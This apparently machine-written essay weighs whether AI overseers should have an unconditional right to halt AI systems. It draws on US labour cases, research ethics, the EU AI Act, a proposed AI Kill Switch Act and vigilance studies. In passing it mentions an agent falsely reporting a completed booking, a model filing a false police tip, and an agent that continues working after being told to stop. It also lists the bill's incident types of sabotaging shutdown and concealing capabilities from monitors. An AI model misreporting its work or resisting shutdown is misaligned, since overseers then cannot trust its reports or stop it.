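# Should human overseers hold an unconditional right to end an AI interaction?

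## Who oversees AI systems, and what it means to end an interaction

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, an established criterion or a legal rule calls for it. Examples include a radiologist who corrects an AI tool's reading of a head scan and an engineer who reads each command an AI program proposes before letting it run. An overseer is anyone whose job is to watch, test or authorise what an AI system does.

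Human overseers often intervene by stopping an AI system. Few people dispute that somebody should be able to do this, and the EU AI Act already requires a way to interrupt high-risk systems. There is less agreement about the conditions. An overseer may have to explain her decision, ask permission first, or face consequences if the alarm turns out to be false. An unconditional right to stop would remove all of those conditions.

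AI agents have prompted much of the recent interest in stopping AI systems. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as AI systems that pursue goals by acting, whereas earlier systems mostly answered questions or prepared information. An agent breaks a goal into smaller ones, uses tools such as a web browser or a database, and carries out the steps with little human involvement. Some of those steps go badly wrong. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) mentions several hacks and a model from the AI company Anthropic that submitted a false tip in a police homicide case.

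### Three overseers at work

Three invented but ordinary jobs show how much overseers differ.

A reviewer reads and judges an AI system's outputs or the records of its actions. At a company whose AI agent handles customer complaints and can issue refunds, a reviewer might read perhaps a hundred transcripts in an eight-hour shift while the agent goes on serving other customers. Anthropic defines a transcript as the complete record of a run, including the agent's replies, reasoning, tool use and intermediate results. Even that record may not settle what happened. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent can end a run by reporting that it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. Most of the transcripts the reviewer reads are dull, but a few are upsetting, and one might show the agent refunding money to a fraudster.

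A red-teamer, someone who tries to make an AI system misbehave to find its faults, is 60 turns into a 100-turn session with an unreleased chatbot. Each turn is one message from him and one reply. He has spent the afternoon playing an abusive character who wants help poisoning a relative. His session is part of an evaluation, a structured test in which people set an AI system tasks and score what it does. The evaluation plan requires all 100 turns.

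An approver is an overseer whose consent an AI agent needs before it takes an action. One example is an engineer supervising a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, as it migrates her company's customer database. The agent must copy every record into a new system, check the copies, point the company's website at the new system and delete the old one. Before certain steps, it shows her a permission prompt, which asks her to allow or deny one particular command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes prompts of this kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file.

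Human approvers now see fewer permission prompts because automated decisions are the default on several of Anthropic's plans. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approved 97% of these prompts. Most were probably for safe, routine commands, but a rate that high also suggests approval fatigue, the habit of granting requests without examining them. A person who still approves each step by hand is therefore likely doing so because the steps matter, as in a migration of customer records.

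The approver also started the migration and wants it finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this double role is common. People who use an agent for their own ends also have to give it permission, check its choices and foresee their possible consequences.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human involvement by what happens if the overseer does nothing. A "gate" is someone whose contribution the process needs to produce any output, and a "switch" is someone who can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself. The approver is a gate for every command that needs her consent. The red-teamer is much like a gate, since the chatbot produces nothing until he types again. The reviewer reads conversations that are already over, so she is neither a gate nor a switch for them and can only affect what the agent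 does in future. If the company held each reply until she had read it, she could still catch a bad one in time. As things stand, the agent keeps issuing refunds if the reviewer walks away, whereas the migration stops at the next prompt if the approver does, unless a colleague takes over.

### Four acts that can end an interaction

Suppose the agent asks the approver for permission to delete the old customer table, and she isn't sure that it has checked the copy. She could deny that command and let the rest of the task continue (a refusal). She could stop all of the agent's activity (a halt), either temporarily (a pause) or permanently (a termination). She could hand the decision to a database specialist (escalation), or leave and let a colleague deal with the request (withdrawal). People might describe any of these as ending the interaction, but their consequences are quite different.

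An overseer who can refuse a workflow cannot necessarily interrupt it or reverse its effects. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about consent screens, which don't let a person interrupt a workflow if they appear only before it starts. Interrupting it requires that a withdrawal of permission take effect while the agent is working, and that some part of the system be able to block the agent's next tool call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for a wider set of abilities, including stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, revoking access to tools and rolling back staged actions. Rolling back goes further than stopping an agent, which prevents more damage but does not undo the damage already done.

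Each act also puts its main cost on somebody.

| Act | Reviewer, full shift | Red-teamer, 100 turns | Approver, database migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Colleagues, who inherit the unread transcripts | The evaluation team, which loses the remaining turns or has to find a replacement | The company, whose migration waits for another approver |
| Refusal | Usually nobody, since the actions are over; customers, if replies wait for her approval | The evaluation team, if the chatbot has proposed an action and nobody sees its result | The company, if the command was sound and the task needed it |
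| Halt | Customers who were waiting for the agent's help | The evaluation team, whose test ends without a full result | Customers, if their records are split between two databases |
| Escalation | A senior reviewer, who takes on the decision | The head of the evaluation, who takes on the decision | The specialist, and the company while the agent waits |

When an overseer ends an interaction, the lost time and money are almost entirely other people's. This gives an employer a defensible reason to attach conditions to stopping, because an overseer who loses little by stopping may do it too often.

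Stopping an agent is also only one part of what overseers do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers who use agents, found four forms of oversight work: setting limits before handing over a task, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the results. Pausing or stopping an agent partway is part of monitoring. Baum, Kiener and their co-authors doubt that monitoring can be very effective with agents. They give the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. If its owner approves every message, she gains little from having it, and if she looks only at overall patterns, she learns of some harms too late. They want overseers to set rules in advance, including the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to a person. Someone must still be available to take over, and it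 remains an open question under what conditions that person may stop the agent.

### What makes a right to stop unconditional

A right to perform any of the four acts is unconditional if it meets four conditions: the overseer need not give a reason, she needs no prior permission, she suffers no penalty (such as lost pay, a poor appraisal or fewer shifts), and nobody can overrule her before the act takes effect. A manager who disagrees can still restart the agent ten minutes later, so the right does not guarantee that the agent stays stopped.

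A right can have some of these parts and lack others. The approver's company might give her a stop button that needs no one's agreement and works before anyone can overrule her. But after every halt, she has to fill in a form explaining why, and the lost hours count against her in her yearly appraisal. Her employer can still truthfully say that she has the authority to stop the agent whenever she likes.

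Public statements on the subject often leave open whether people can be penalised for halting a model. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella as writing that an "authorized person should always be able to pause or shut down a model". This covers who may halt a model and when, but a company could comply with it and still make those people file a report and dock their bonuses for doing so.

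The four parts are also different kinds of right, which Wesley Hohfeld's legal theory helps to distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) explains that Hohfeld, an American jurist (1879–1918), broke rights down into four elements.

- A liberty (the encyclopedia prefers "privilege") is the absence of a duty. An overseer who need give no reason has a liberty to keep quiet, much as US presidents who invoke executive privilege deny that they have a duty to hand over evidence.
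- A power is the ability to change what people may or must do. A ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck gives him a duty that he did not have before. An approver who halts the migration does something similar to her colleagues, who may not run the agent again until someone with the authority restarts it. If she needs no permission, she can use that power on her own decision.
- A claim is a duty that someone else owes to the right-holder. Freedom from penalty is a claim against the employer.
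- An immunity is protection against another person's power. An admiral can relieve a captain of command, so the captain has a power to give orders and no immunity against the admiral. An overseer whose manager can cancel a halt before it takes effect is in the captain's position.

The distinction between a liberty and a power matters most for what follows. The reviewer needs only a liberty to go home, meaning that she has no duty to stay. Taking the refund agent out of service requires a power, because a halt binds other people. A good argument for letting tired reviewers leave therefore doesn't by itself justify letting them switch the agent off.

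An unconditional right can still be limited in scope. In the encyclopedia's example, owning a computer does not give anyone the liberty to use it to hack into someone else's. Similarly, the red-teamer's right could be unconditional within his own session without giving him any say over anyone else's.

An overseer with the right to end an interaction may also lack a working way to do so, or not know when to use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) counts overseers as effective only if they have causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An unconditional right mainly affects causal power. It might also help with intentions if fear of the consequences keeps an overseer from acting, but it doesn't give the overseer relevant knowledge, such as whether the agent has checked its copy of the customer table.

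### The argument in four premises

The case for the right needs two terms. A missed stop is a case in which the overseer lets something continue that should have been stopped, and a false stop is a case in which she stops something that should have continued. The premises are these:

1. An overseer's judgement declines during the work.
2. Overseers carry on past the point at which they should stop.
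3. Having to justify a stop deters justified stops.
4. A false stop usually costs less than a missed one.

If all four premises are true, overseers miss stops they ought to make, their working conditions make them miss more, and the extra false stops that come with freedom are worth accepting. But the premises support somewhat different policies. If a reviewer's judgement declines over a shift, that is a reason to let her leave and have a fresh colleague take over. It is a weaker reason to let her halt the agent late in the shift, when her judgement is worst. The deterrent effect of having to justify a halt is relevant to whether reviewers should have to give reasons or face penalties, but has little to do with whether a manager may overrule them. Only the comparison of missed stops with false stops directly supports a halt that takes effect before anyone can object.

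On judgement, Mitchell and her co-authors write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less its human operator practises the task and follows what is going on, which leaves the operator less prepared for the rare occasions when the system fails. Some of that decline happens over an afternoon and some over years. A right to end an interaction early could help with the short-term decline, but it will not restore a skill that the reviewer has not used for months. Mitchell and her co-authors reject the main objection, which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines.

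The claim that overseers carry on too long is about their willingness to stop. Gaube and her co-authors list willingness and authority as separate things an overseer needs in order to intervene. The red-teamer has completed 60 turns and has 40 left. The approver has spent her whole day on the migration, and it is nearly done. Both may be prone to the sunk-commitment effect, the tendency to continue something because time, effort or money has already gone into it. Employers can add to the pressure, for instance by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of whatever the AI system produces. One objection is that if people carry on even when they are free to stop, a freer right to stop will change little.

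Having to give a reason may discourage an overseer from stepping in early. Gaube and her co-authors describe monitoring as gradually collecting cues until there are enough to warrant intervention. At first, the overseer may have only a hunch. The approver might notice that the agent's last three commands touched a table it had no obvious reason to use, and be unable to say more than that. If she has to defend a halt in writing, she needs enough evidence to convince a sceptical manager as well as herself, and she may wait for it while the agent keeps working. In the same researchers' template for designing oversight, however, overseers record their rationale for accountability and audit. Without such records, an organisation can hardly tell whether a stop was sound or careless.

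The comparison of costs can be put in a line of arithmetic. Let *p* be the overseer's probability that the agent ought to be stopped, *M* the cost of a missed stop and *F* the cost of a false one. Carrying on has an expected cost of *pM*, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Stopping is the cheaper choice whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a missed stop does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary one (an invented ratio). The overseer should then halt the agent whenever the probability that a stop is needed exceeds 5%. Halting at a probability just above that is the right decision, even though about 19 in 20 such stops will turn out to be unnecessary. To her manager, she will seem to keep raising false alarms. If each one counts against her, she has an incentive to wait until she is far surer than 5%, so the comparison of harms lends support to the claim about justification.

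Whether to stop an AI system depends on how the harm of a needless stop compares with the harm of failing to stop, and that comparison can change from one minute to the next. Nobody can fully take back a false tip to the police, so a short pause before sending one would do little harm by comparison. But some needless stops are also harmful. Stopping a database migration halfway, with some customers' records in the old database and some in the new, may do more harm than the mistake the overseer feared.

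## How unconditional existing rights to stop are

Workers and research participants have had rights to stop for decades, and lawmakers have begun to write rules about stopping AI systems. Very few of these rights have all four parts of an unconditional right. The most closely argued examples are in US labour law, because US courts have had to decide how sure a worker must be before she stops work.

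### Miners who walked out

The US Supreme Court set the strictest standard in *Gateway Coal v. Mine Workers* in January 1974. Geyelin (1974), in *Labor Law*, describes how the case began. A ventilation structure collapsed at a coal mine and cut the airflow so badly that everyone had to leave, yet the company's log showed normal airflow for the same period. Pennsylvania began criminal proceedings against the three foremen responsible for the measurements, and the miners voted not to work unless the company suspended the foremen. The company suspended them but later reinstated two, and the miners went on strike. They rejected the company's offer of arbitration by an outside umpire.

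Their contract did not expressly forbid strikes, but it sent disputes to arbitration, and the Court inferred from this a promise not to strike over them. Section 502 of the Taft-Hartley Act makes an exception to such promises. Workers who stop in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work" are not legally on strike. The appeals court had thought an honest fear of physical danger was enough. Eight of the nine justices disagreed and required "ascertainable, objective evidence" of an abnormally dangerous condition.

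Without such evidence, the Court said, judges would face a "wholly speculative" inquiry into the workers' motives. Geyelin agrees, adding that an objective test is easier to apply and better prevents abuse. An employer accepts arbitration in return for uninterrupted work, and would gain little if a union could present any grievance as a safety matter. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, called coal mining the "most dangerous occupation in America" and thought Congress had meant to treat safety disputes differently from others.

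Abuse is less of a worry with someone who oversees an AI system. A reviewer who halts a refund agent gains no leverage over her pay. She might get to finish early, but her employer can prevent that by giving her other work. However, an overseer would find the evidence standard harder to meet than the miners did, since they at least had a suspicious log to point to. An approver who has noticed three odd commands has only a hunch, and much of what she knows about the migration comes from the agent's own reports.

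Employers can also agree to much looser terms. The Third Circuit's *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corporation v. United Mine Workers of America* (1975) concerned a contract that gave each mine a safety committee chosen by the union. If the committee believed an area was imminently dangerous and recommended clearing it, the employer had to comply. In July 1974, the committee at a Pennsylvania mine found imminent danger because some machines lacked the protective canopies that federal rules required. Federal inspectors disagreed, and a trial judge ordered the miners back to work. The appeals court threw out that order for the areas the committee had named. The company had promised to act on the committee's belief, so the judge's different view of the evidence did not matter.

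Among the employees' rights considered here, the committee's power to have an area cleared comes closest to an unconditional right to stop work. The committee needed nobody's permission, and the company had to clear the area before it could dispute the decision. Members who acted capriciously could lose their seats, and a joint industry committee made the final decision on whether the danger was real. The power covered only the affected area, and no single miner could use it.

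Judge Max Rosenn, who dissented in part, suspected the committee of bad faith. According to the union's own inspector, only two of the few hundred mines in his district had canopies on all the equipment concerned, yet no other committee had declared an imminent danger. This committee had also waited six months after the rule took effect. Rosenn would have let the company resist if it could prove bad faith. The majority did not decide whether a completely unfounded belief would have been enough, because the missing canopies gave the committee's belief some basis.

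### Refusing dangerous work

The U.S. Supreme Court considered an individual worker's right to refuse dangerous work in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). At an appliance factory in Ohio, a wire-mesh screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell from overhead conveyors. Maintenance workers sometimes had to step onto it, and in June 1974 one of them fell through to his death. Two colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to their managers and asked how to reach the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The plant's safety director gave them the contact details but told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. The next night, their foreman ordered them onto an old section of the screen. They refused, lost six hours' pay and received written reprimands.

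The Court unanimously upheld a Labor Department regulation that protected refusals of this kind. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* lists four conditions. Where possible, the worker must have asked the employer to remove the danger, without success. She must genuinely believe an imminent danger exists. A reasonable person must agree that there is a real danger of death or serious injury. There must also be too little time to fix the problem through the usual channels, such as an OSHA inspection. If her employer retaliates, she has 30 days to complain.

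This test is easier to meet than the one in *Gateway Coal*, because a reasonable belief can turn out to be false. The regulation would have protected Deemer and Cornwell even if an engineer had shown a week later that the screen would have held, provided their fear was reasonable at the time. The test can also protect stops that usually prove unnecessary. Most people would call a 5% chance of a fatal fall a real danger, even though nearly all refusals at those odds would prove needless. So an overseer who must give a reason doesn't necessarily have to wait until she is nearly certain. That depends largely on whether reviewers judge her reason by what she knew at the time or by how things turned out.

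The Court noted that a worker who relies on the regulation may still be fired or reprimanded if a judge later finds that she acted unreasonably or in bad faith. Her pay is also uncertain. The justices had no doubt that the reprimands were discrimination, but they left the question of the six hours' lost pay to the trial court. Congress had earlier dropped a proposal, soon nicknamed "strike with pay", that would have let some workers stay away from toxic substances on full wages.

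The regulation also gives workers no power over anybody else. They cannot make the employer repair the hazard or "clear the dangerous workplace of others". This limit helped the Court uphold the regulation. Whirlpool pointed out that in 1970 Congress refused to let Labor Department officials shut down a dangerous plant, even temporarily, and argued that ordinary employees could hardly have more authority than the department. The Court answered that the regulation only let employees avoid a danger to themselves. In Hohfeld's terms, Deemer and Cornwell had a liberty to stay off the screen but no power to close the line beneath it.

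The regulation is of little use to most people who oversee AI systems because they aren't the ones in danger. Deemer and Cornwell could have fallen, but someone who approves a coding agent's actions is in no physical danger if the agent deletes a customer table.

US railways offer a closer precedent. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, an employer may not retaliate against a rail or transit worker for refusing to authorise the use of equipment, track or structures that present an imminent safety hazard. The worker must act in good faith, have no reasonable alternative, and reasonably believe that someone could soon die or be seriously injured. A track inspector who withholds her approval does much the same job as the engineer who denies a coding agent's command, and she does it largely to protect passengers. But split customer records would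 not qualify, because the danger must be death or serious injury.

Workplace stop-work policies and airline go-around policies may promise more than the law requires, but an employer can usually change a policy it wrote.

### Why research participants can simply leave

Participants in medical research have a much wider right. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for such research, requires doctors to tell participants that they may withdraw their consent "at any time without reprisal". The Declaration doesn't mention reasons at that point, but the EU's 2014 regulation on clinical trials lets participants leave "without having to provide any justification" and without suffering for it. They need no permission, and the researchers can't keep them in the trial while considering the withdrawal, so their right has all four parts.

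The right to withdraw is so wide because of what researchers do to participants. They may give a healthy volunteer an untested drug, or take his blood for a study that will never benefit him. His consent makes this acceptable, and it must last as long as the study does. Once he changes his mind, even for poor reasons, a doctor who gave him the next injection would be injecting him against his will. If he had to justify withdrawing, the doctor could reject his reasons, and a patient who depends on that doctor for treatment may find it hard to argue. Because of this dependence, the Declaration also forbids doctors to let a withdrawal harm their relationship with the patient.

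Leaving a trial also imposes fairly little on other people. The researchers lose the data the participant would have supplied, but under the EU regulation they can still use what they collected before he left, and the trial goes on without him. The older Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, went further and gave the subject the liberty "to bring the experiment to an end" if he felt physically or mentally unable to continue. Leaving ends an experiment that has only one subject, but not a trial with a thousand participants, and the Declaration of Helsinki gives each participant only the right to leave.

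Most of this reasoning does not apply to an employee who oversees an AI system. She has agreed to do a job for pay, and the system does nothing to her body. The interactions she can stop are largely other people's. If she halts the refund agent, its customers have to wait, and withdrawing her own consent to the work does not justify making them wait.

The reasoning does apply when the work itself is hard on the overseer, as it can be for the red-teamer playing an abusive role and the reviewer reading upsetting transcripts. They can judge better than a manager how much more they can take, and having to describe their distress to get permission might well add to it. This is a good argument for letting them leave without explanation, but not for letting them stop the AI system, since a colleague can take over.

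The difference between an employee and a research participant can be small. If a university recruited the red-teamer as a volunteer for a study of how people talk to chatbots, an ethics committee would probably treat him as a research participant, and he could leave after 60 turns even if the plan called for 100. A company employee doing the same work has no such right, although the material is just as unpleasant for him, and his employer has a claim on his time. One compromise is to let him drop the task and give him different work for the rest of the day. The House committee's "strike with pay" proposal similarly let employers move absent workers to safe tasks, which the committee thought would prevent abuse.

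An overseer's unconditional right to end an AI interaction therefore needs a different justification from the participant's right to stop. It would have to be based on what happens to customers, patients or the public if the overseer hesitates.

### What the EU AI Act gives an overseer

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Two articles deal with overseers of high-risk systems. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces with amendments up to July 2026, requires providers to give overseers certain powers over these systems. Under point (d), an overseer must be able to override or reverse the system's output, and to decide against using the system "in any particular situation". Point (e) requires a stop button, or something equivalent, with which the overseer can halt the system in a safe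 state, where it does no further harm and people can resume or undo its work.

Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Together, the two articles require a working stop button and a person with the authority to press it, which probably rules out some conditions. A deployer would struggle to show that its overseer had the necessary authority if she needed a manager's signature before every halt, or if the manager could cancel her halt before it took effect. But neither article mentions reasons or penalties, so a deployer could still demand an explanation for every halt and penalise the overseer for the lost time. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements oversight. Whether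 the overseer could challenge the penalty would depend on national employment law. Article 87 of the Act protects people who report breaches of it, but stopping a system is not the same as reporting a breach.

This gap matters if fear of the consequences affects what overseers do, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own data protection watchdog, thinks it can. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists common mistaken beliefs about oversight, including the belief that operators have real authority to decide. Operators may let an output stand because they fear what will happen to them if they override it and it later proves correct. The document offers this as an observation and doesn't measure how often it happens. Its example is about a lack of formal power. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students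 lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Article 14 gives overseers a stronger position in one case, when an AI system identifies a person remotely, for example from his face. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either of them can decline without having to persuade anyone that the match is wrong, though the deployer could presumably look for someone else to confirm it. The article also doesn't protect a person who declines from a poor appraisal. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where the law considers it disproportionate.

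As of December 2026, an overseer in the EU cannot yet rely on either article. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws regulate. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain both articles, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* by the law firm Steptoe.

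Many overseers will not be able to rely on them after 2027 either. An agent that refunds customers or migrates a database is probably not a high-risk system. The red-teamer's chatbot is unreleased, and the Act exempts most testing before a product reaches the market. It separately exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Someone who reviews the output of software that sorts job applications is more likely to be covered.

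### The proposed American kill switch

In the United States, a pending bill would let a member of the cabinet order a stop. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the bill, by Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on 23 July 2026. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers companies that offer others AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down altogether.

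The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First, though, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
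- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The response must be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary must send Congress a report on what prompted it. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary failed to answer within five days, the request would count as rejected. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

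The Secretary's power is fairly clear on three of the four parts. She must have a reason and report it, she must consult two officials but doesn't need their consent, and an appeal does not delay her order. The bill doesn't cover the fourth part, penalties for a Secretary who gets it wrong. Her power is close to the one Congress refused to give Labor Department officials in 1970, when opponents objected that officials could badly disrupt a business without any judicial safeguard. The new bill would also let an official act before a judge had seen the case, but only against a few very large companies.

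An overseer inside one of those companies would gain almost nothing from the bill. Interference with a "lawful instruction" to shut down triggers government action, but the bill doesn't define whose instructions are lawful. If a reviewer told a model to stop and it carried on, the company might argue that she had no authority to stop it, and the bill would not settle the dispute. Red-teamers get even less protection, because an incident counts only if it happens outside red-teaming and other structured testing. This exclusion is sensible, since a red-teamer's job is to provoke bad behaviour and testing would be unworkable if every success led to a government shutdown. But it leaves a red-teamer's right to stop entirely up to the employer.

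The bill has not become law. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). On 12 November, *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, still listed it among several proposals. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

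### Rules for the model and rules for people

Some AI companies have also written rules that require their models to accept being stopped. These are easy to confuse with rules about who may stop a model.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal reported that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide its development work from 2027. The company has a practical reason to want such a rule, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) assesses, among other risks, the possibility that a model could undermine human control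 until nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. The most basic is faithfulness to human intent. Models are to serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. The 2025 versions were more specific about stopping, and told models not to adopt evading shutdown as a goal of their own.

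Suppose the approver tells her coding agent to stop, but it keeps copying records to finish the job. A rule like Microsoft's addresses this failure if training makes the model follow it. Now suppose the agent would stop at once, but her company requires her to get a manager's approval before interrupting a migration. She still can't stop it on her own judgement, and training the agent wouldn't help because the obstacle is company policy.

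Having a model obey anyone who tells it to stop wouldn't be a wise solution either. If the refund agent did that, one angry customer could take it away from everybody else. Models therefore need a way to recognise whose order counts. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec ranked instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the company building on the model, then the user's. A model can use this ranking to put the company's instructions above the customer's, but the ranking doesn't settle which employees should be allowed to speak for the company. Satya Nadella's statement that an "authorized person" should always be able to stop a model also leaves the employer to decide who that person is.

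Even a person authorised to stop an AI system may not control the means of stopping it. Feldgoise and colleagues, who work on AI policy at Georgetown University, point out that the person with technical control over a shutdown may not be the system's developer or owner. Stopping a system might mean blocking its network connection or disconnecting the chips it runs on, and somebody has to know who controls that mechanism and how to reach them.

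The table below scores each right on the four parts. "Silent" means the rule doesn't address the matter, which usually leaves it to the employer or to other laws.

| Who may stop, and under what rule | No reason needed | No prior permission needed | No penalty | Nobody can overrule the stop before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miners who walk out despite a no-strike promise (*Gateway Coal*) | No; they need objective evidence of abnormal danger | Yes | Only if they have that evidence | Yes, though a court can order them back |
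| A miners' safety committee (*Jones & Laughlin*) | Partly; belief is enough, but the committee must report its findings | Yes | Partly; members who act capriciously can lose their seats | Yes |
| A worker who refuses dangerous work (*Whirlpool*) | No; she needs a reasonable belief in a deadly or serious danger | Yes, but she must first ask for a repair where possible | Partly; she is protected if her belief was reasonable, and her pay is uncertain | Yes |
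| A US rail or transit worker who refuses to authorise equipment | No; she needs a reasonable belief in a deadly or serious danger | Yes | Only if she meets the conditions | Yes, as far as her own authorisation goes |
| A research participant who withdraws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An overseer under the EU AI Act (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Silent | Probably | Silent | Probably |
| The Secretary of Homeland Security under the AI Kill Switch Act (not yet law) | No; she needs a covered incident and must report to Congress | Yes, after consulting two officials | Silent | Yes |
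| A company's own overseer under the AI Kill Switch Act (not yet law) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| An overseer of a model that follows Microsoft's draft code or OpenAI's Model Spec | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

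## How attention declines during oversight

Existing law gives most overseers little protection when they stop an AI system, so an argument for more protection has to start from how people behave when they watch a machine. Its first premise is that overseers' judgement declines as they work. Psychologists have studied one part of that judgement, attention, since the Second World War. They agree that people who watch for something rare tend to notice it less often as time passes, but they disagree about why. The disagreement matters here because a right to stop would help with only some of the possible causes.

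### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory task Mackworth built to imitate this work. For two hours, observers watched a hand move round a blank clock face in regular steps and had to report each of its occasional double jumps.

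Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research. Later experiments with other tasks suggest that the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

If a reviewer's attention followed the same curve, it would be about as low at ten in the morning as at four in the afternoon. Letting her go home at four would do little for her attention, though it might help with other kinds of tiredness. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts Mackworth's finding that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on how well observers were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to concentrate had no effect.

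Most overseers look for signals that last longer than those in the clock test. A double jump is over in an instant, whereas a transcript stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished, and a permission prompt stays there until someone answers it. When the psychologist Donald Broadbent summed up the research in 1971, he concluded that detection doesn't decline for signals that stay in view. Mackworth's result therefore applies most directly to someone who watches an agent's commands scroll past. It applies least to a red-teamer, who is trying to produce the misbehaviour he is looking for and may see a lot of it.

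Hemmerich and her co-authors argue that the decrement matters outside the laboratory, though some psychologists doubt that it matters much there. They point to drivers of automated cars and military surveillance staff, who also detect less as time goes on. They also mention an exception, a study in which people who read mammograms did not get worse at detecting signs of cancer over time, perhaps because they knew how serious a miss would be.

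### Overloaded or bored

The decline in attention has two main explanations, which are nearly opposite. One is that watching for a faint, infrequent signal is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than the observer can replace them. This fits experiments in which harder tasks produced steeper declines and lack of sleep made the decline worse. The other is that the task is so dull that the mind wanders. This fits experiments in which people did worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, reported more stray thoughts over time, and improved when the task became more varied.

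The explanations imply different remedies for the approver. Suppose her company stops asking her about routine commands and shows her only the risky ones. This should help if she is overloaded, but if she is bored, she now has long stretches with nothing to do and may be thinking about something else when the important prompt appears. Hemmerich and colleagues report one experiment in which attention declined under both light and heavy loads but held steady under a moderate one. Other researchers have not always been able to repeat that result.

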